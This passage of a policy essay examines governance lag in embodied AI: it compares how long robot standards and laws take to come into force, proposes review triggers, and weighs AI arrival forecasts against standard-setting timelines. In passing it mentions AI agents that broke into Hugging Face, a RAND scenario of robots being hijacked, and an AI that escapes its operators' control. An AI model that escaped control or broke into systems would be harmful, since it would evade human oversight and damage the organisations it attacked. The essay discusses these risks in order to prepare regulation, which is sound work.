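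| Distributive | Help for the workers and regions that lose out | Time from a measurable effect on wages, hours or jobs to the delivery of support | Funds that pay out automatically, financed by employers or by a charge on deployment |

His fourth remedy is to agree in advance on triggers, or thresholds that oblige an authority to act on what the reports show. A response counts as substantive only if it creates an enforceable duty, opens a formal review, activates funding or delivers support. Public statements and preliminary consultations don't count. By that test, China has not yet responded substantively to emotional dependence on humanoids, because its industry ministry has only consulted on a plan to write a standard.

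For warehouses, Liu suggests that an authority start a review if robots' operating hours rise by more than 20% in a year while workers' hours on the affected tasks fall by more than 10%. A company would meet this test if its robots' hours rose from 10,000 to 12,500 a month (25%) and its workers' hours moving goods fell from 40,000 to 34,000 (15%). If the company moved all the affected workers to picking, nobody would lose a job and the change would not appear in employment statistics. But picking all day may cause the minor injuries that Burtch and colleagues found in robotic warehouses.

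A company could avoid the trigger by recording the same work under another task, so Liu wants auditable data and outside verification. He acknowledges that nobody has validated his thresholds. More importantly, he offers a framework without measuring the three lags, so his claim that governance lag is the biggest risk of embodied AI rests on reasoning. He argues that the lag comes before the other harms and makes them worse, because officials cannot limit damage they have not noticed. Sárosi (2025) gives some support in *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, where his review of 121 studies found that the adaptation of key safety standards trailed technical advances.

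Observational lag also affects advanced AI. On 5 November 2026, METR reported that AI development at Anthropic was, very roughly, twice as fast as in previous years. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) says that four METR researchers had spent 11 weeks at the company, but that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence as proprietary. A regulator with years of experience in robotics would face the same problem if it had no legal right to see the data.

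### From proposal to force

The table below measures how long several rules for robots have taken or should take. The British act covers driverless cars.

| Rule | Start | End | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 25785-1, on robots that must balance | Project approved, May 2025 | Planned publication, May 2028 | 36 months |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Proposed, April 2021 | Applies from January 2027 | 26 months to adoption + 43 to application = 69 months |
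| Britain's Automated Vehicles Act | Bill introduced, November 2023 | Government's target for full effect, second half of 2027 | 6 months to become law + 38 to 43 = 44 to 49 months |
| China's mandatory humanoid standards | Proposed as projects, December 2026 | End of drafting, June 2028 at the earliest | 18 months + time for approval and any transition |
| China's export licences for some legged robots | Announced, 30 November 2026 | In force, 29 December 2026 | 29 days |

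More than 60% of the time the Machinery Regulation took came after its adoption. Lawmakers chose that delay to give manufacturers and assessors time to adapt, and they can choose a shorter one. They did so for the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, which applied a year after the Act entered into force.

ISO 25785-1 is scheduled to take 36 months, but it will take longer than that to matter. Carole Franklin of the Association for Advancing Automation, an American trade body, told ZDNet Korea that the schedule is fast for a standard. Its 120 or more experts have to agree on the text, and they held their first three meetings in Boston, Barcelona and Seoul over about seven months. At that rate they will meet around ten times before publication. The work also began before the official start date, because in June 2024 the IEEE gave a study group a year to find the gaps in existing standards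 for humanoids, as ANSI's *IEEE Announces Study Group to Focus on Humanoid Robots, Standards Needs* (2024) reports. Counted from then, the schedule is 47 months.

Publication could also be delayed. ISO lists the document as a committee draft, which comes before a wider vote called the enquiry. The enquiry on the revised service-robot standard, ISO 13482, closed in November 2024, according to iTeh Standards' *Robotics*, a catalogue entry for the European version. Nineteen months later, the standard was still awaiting approval. A similar wait would probably delay ISO 25785-1 until after May 2028.

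Even then, nobody would have to follow ISO 25785-1. It could gain legal weight in Europe as a harmonised standard, and DIN, Germany's standards body, lists a European adoption project that began in January 2026. The EU harmonised the latest industrial robot standards 19 months after they were published. If ISO 25785-1 took as long, robots that met it would be presumed to meet the EU legal requirements it covers from December 2029, four and a half years after the ISO project was approved. The standard covers only the robot, and a separate part on installing such robots in workplaces is still to come.

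### Does Chinese speed have a cost?

China appears to work about twice as fast as ISO, with 18 months for drafting compared with 36 for the whole ISO project. But China's ministry started 19 months later, so both texts are due at about the same time. Akin Gump's *Guiding Opinions on the Innovation and Development of Humanoid Robots* (2023) dates China's first national policy on humanoids to October 2023. Measured from then, the first mandatory standards will have taken at least 56 months.

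Some steps were still quick. In September 2024 the ministry opened a consultation on creating a committee for humanoid standards, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Opened consultation on the Plan for the Establishment*. Seventeen months later, the committee released its plan for the whole field. Beijing Municipal Government's *China's First National Standards for Humanoid Robots Approved for Development* (2025) shows that drafting of some technical standards began before the plan was ready.

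The time for public comment has shrunk as the rules have become more binding. People had 38 days to comment on the committee and 30 on the August 2026 draft guideline for developing standards. They had seven days to comment on the nine mandatory standards and had to email a form, according to MIIT's *关于公开征求《人形机器人 电气安全要求》等9项强制性国家标准制修订计划项目意见的公示* (2026). A manufacturer that already sits on the committee can answer within a week, but a care-home residents' group probably can't.

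The seven-day comment period limits public input less than it seems to, because it concerned only whether to start the projects, and another round of comments should follow on the text itself. A longer process isn't always more open, since European consumer groups struggle to take part in standards work that lasts for years. A comment period of a month or two on the wording would help residents most, and would add little to the 18 months.

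There is less evidence on enforcement because no mandatory humanoid standard is in force yet. China's rules on companion apps offer a partial comparison. Eastern Eye reports that after they took effect in July 2026, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent removed intimate role-play from some of their chatbots. Fast rules can therefore change what large companies do. But it is much harder to check whether a robot encourages dependence than whether a chatbot still offers a function, which outsiders can easily see. Inspectors would also have many products to check, since Xinhua reports that Chinese companies had developed more than 400 humanoid models by July.

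China is also deploying the robots before it finishes the rules. In June the industry ministry and the state-assets regulator began a programme that aims to have humanoids in regular use in selected settings by the end of 2026, with capacity to deploy on the scale of 10,000 units. Even if output stays at the expected 100,000 a year, Chinese factories will make another 150,000 humanoids while the committees draft the mandatory standards. Regulators would then have to decide whether to recall those machines, require changes or leave them alone.

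### When advanced AI might arrive

Forecasters use different milestones, so their dates are not directly comparable. The AI Futures Project, a small research group known for its *AI 2027* scenario, forecasts when AI will automate AI development. Its earlier milestone is the Automated Coder, reached when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026), its director, Daniel Kokotajlo, moved his median forecast for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028.

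The group's August forecast was slightly earlier still. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their original method relied on the length of coding tasks AI can complete. They called its weaknesses huge, because nobody knows what task length would correspond to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite length would. They therefore added two methods, one based on how much AI speeds up programmers at AI companies and the other on revenue.

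METR's November report led to a much larger change. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead et al., 2026) forecast that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027. At roughly that point, a company would rather rely entirely on automated researchers than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI. The forecast assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown and relies on METR's estimate of the speed-up at one company. METR would not have been surprised if the true speed-up were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. Lifland and colleagues published quickly and warned of possible modelling errors, though they thought these were very unlikely to undermine their main conclusions.

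*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, a June 2026 report by the Forecasting Research Institute, is at the other end of the range. Its median expert put AGI at 2050, and its median superforecaster, someone with an excellent record of predictions, put it at 2047. To count as AGI, a system would have to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. Both dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100. The median estimate of the chance that most of the panel would agree this had happened was 80%, so an expert who held both median views would give AGI only about a 40% chance of arriving by 2050 (half of 80%).

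Part of the gap between 2027 and 2050 therefore comes from the definitions, because an AI that excels at AI research might still be worse than good lawyers or accountants at their jobs. The panel also answered in April and May, before METR's report from Anthropic, and the institute says recent benchmark results suggest that its median expert substantially underestimates progress.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam uses data from inside AI companies to defend expectations of slower progress. He argues that benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a computer can mark, while real research is messier. The length of real tasks that OpenAI's systems could complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the AI 2027 scenario implied. He uses little or no data from Anthropic, because the company has not released figures as detailed as OpenAI's. His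 evidence and METR's may therefore describe different companies as well as different kinds of work.

The commentator Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, takes a position between them. He thinks the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 is somewhat less than 50%, but if there is no slowdown, he would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He rejects plans that need more time than that, and plans that fail if the crucial events come later.

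None of these milestones is the same as advanced AI, meaning a system that could do severe, widespread harm. Such a system might be skilled only at breaking into computers, and it might arrive well before AGI. The agents that broke into Hugging Face had already done real damage, though it was far from catastrophic.

### What a three-year standard is worth

Suppose a committee starts work on a new robot standard in January 2027 and publishes it three years later. The table compares this standard with faster and slower rules that start on the same day, for advanced AI arriving in January of 2028, 2035 or 2050.

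| | Arrival in 2028 | Arrival in 2035 | Arrival in 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-year standard, ready January 2030 | 2 years late | 5 years in use | 20 years in use |
| 18-month standard, ready July 2028 | 6 months late | 6.5 years in use | 21.5 years in use |
| Law that takes 69 months, ready October 2032 | 4 years 9 months late | 2 years 3 months in use | 17 years 3 months in use |
| Latest start for a three-year standard to get five years of use | 2020 | 2027 | 2042 |

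Five years is a reasonable minimum because ISO reviews its standards at least that often. By then, companies have applied the rules, accidents have exposed some mistakes and the committee has had a chance to correct them.

If advanced AI arrives in 2028, the standard would be almost useless as preparation, but it may still be worth having. Robots take time to build and install, so most of the machines in RAND's hijacking scenario might not exist until after 2030. A late standard could make those machines harder to misuse, although an AI that had already escaped its operators' control might act before they are built.

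If institutions take years to build, starting now matters most in the case where advanced AI arrives in 2035. A committee that began in 2027 would have five years of experience with its standard by then, while one that waited until 2032 would publish only as the AI arrived.

If AGI arrives in 2050, there is much more time, but the case for starting this year is weaker because the same committee could begin in 2042 and still complete a review. An early start would bring two decades of practice, but an engineer who joined at 45 would have retired by then, and four reviews might leave little of the original text. Any lasting benefit would have to come from the organisation's habits and its ability to train successors. People who expect AGI around 2050 would therefore do better to justify a robot standard by the injuries it prevents in the meantime.

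### If time is short

Someone who expects advanced AI in 2028 can reply that standards are the slowest part of robot governance. Officials can act much faster under powers a legislature has already granted. China's commerce ministry and customs authority gave exporters 29 days' notice of the new licences, which also cover some robot joints, software and technologies, according to Global Times. The US ban on new foreign-made robots relied on an existing list. Both measures restrict trade, though, and don't make robots already in people's homes any safer.

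Preparing would then mean passing the right statute before an emergency. It might let inspectors enter a laboratory, preserve evidence or order a company to suspend a dangerous use. The statute would have to cover AI as well as robots. If lawmakers can agree on that, they don't need to start with robots.

Skilled people can also move quickly. METR and Redwood Research reported on the Hugging Face break-in within six weeks of OpenAI's invitation. A government could lend robot-safety engineers to an AI agency just as fast, and they could start by looking for failures that several safeguards share, though they would still need to work with AI specialists. Skilled people can move quickly only because someone trained them earlier, which is a reason to build expertise now, in whichever field best teaches the needed skill.

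Standards bodies can shorten the wait by publishing interim documents, which need less agreement than a full standard. In February 2016 ISO issued a technical specification, ISO/TS 15066, with force and pressure limits for robots that touch people. Those limits entered the main standard for industrial robots only in 2025, so engineers could use the early version for nine years. A humanoid specification could similarly begin with tests that are already possible, such as how long a robot takes to stand still after a stop signal. Liu makes the same argument about triggers, that setting rough thresholds that officials can revise is better than waiting until the damage is obvious.

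Early documents can be wrong, and manufacturers may build products around the mistakes. A short expiry date would limit this path dependence. The date also has to fit the forecast for advanced AI, because a specification that lasts three years would not be revised in time if advanced AI arrives in 2028.

Governments could also try to delay the arrival of advanced AI, since the AI Futures Project's forecast for 2027 assumes that nobody deliberately slows development. Each year of delay would give a committee a third of the time it needs for a standard that takes three years to develop, but only if the committee had already started work.
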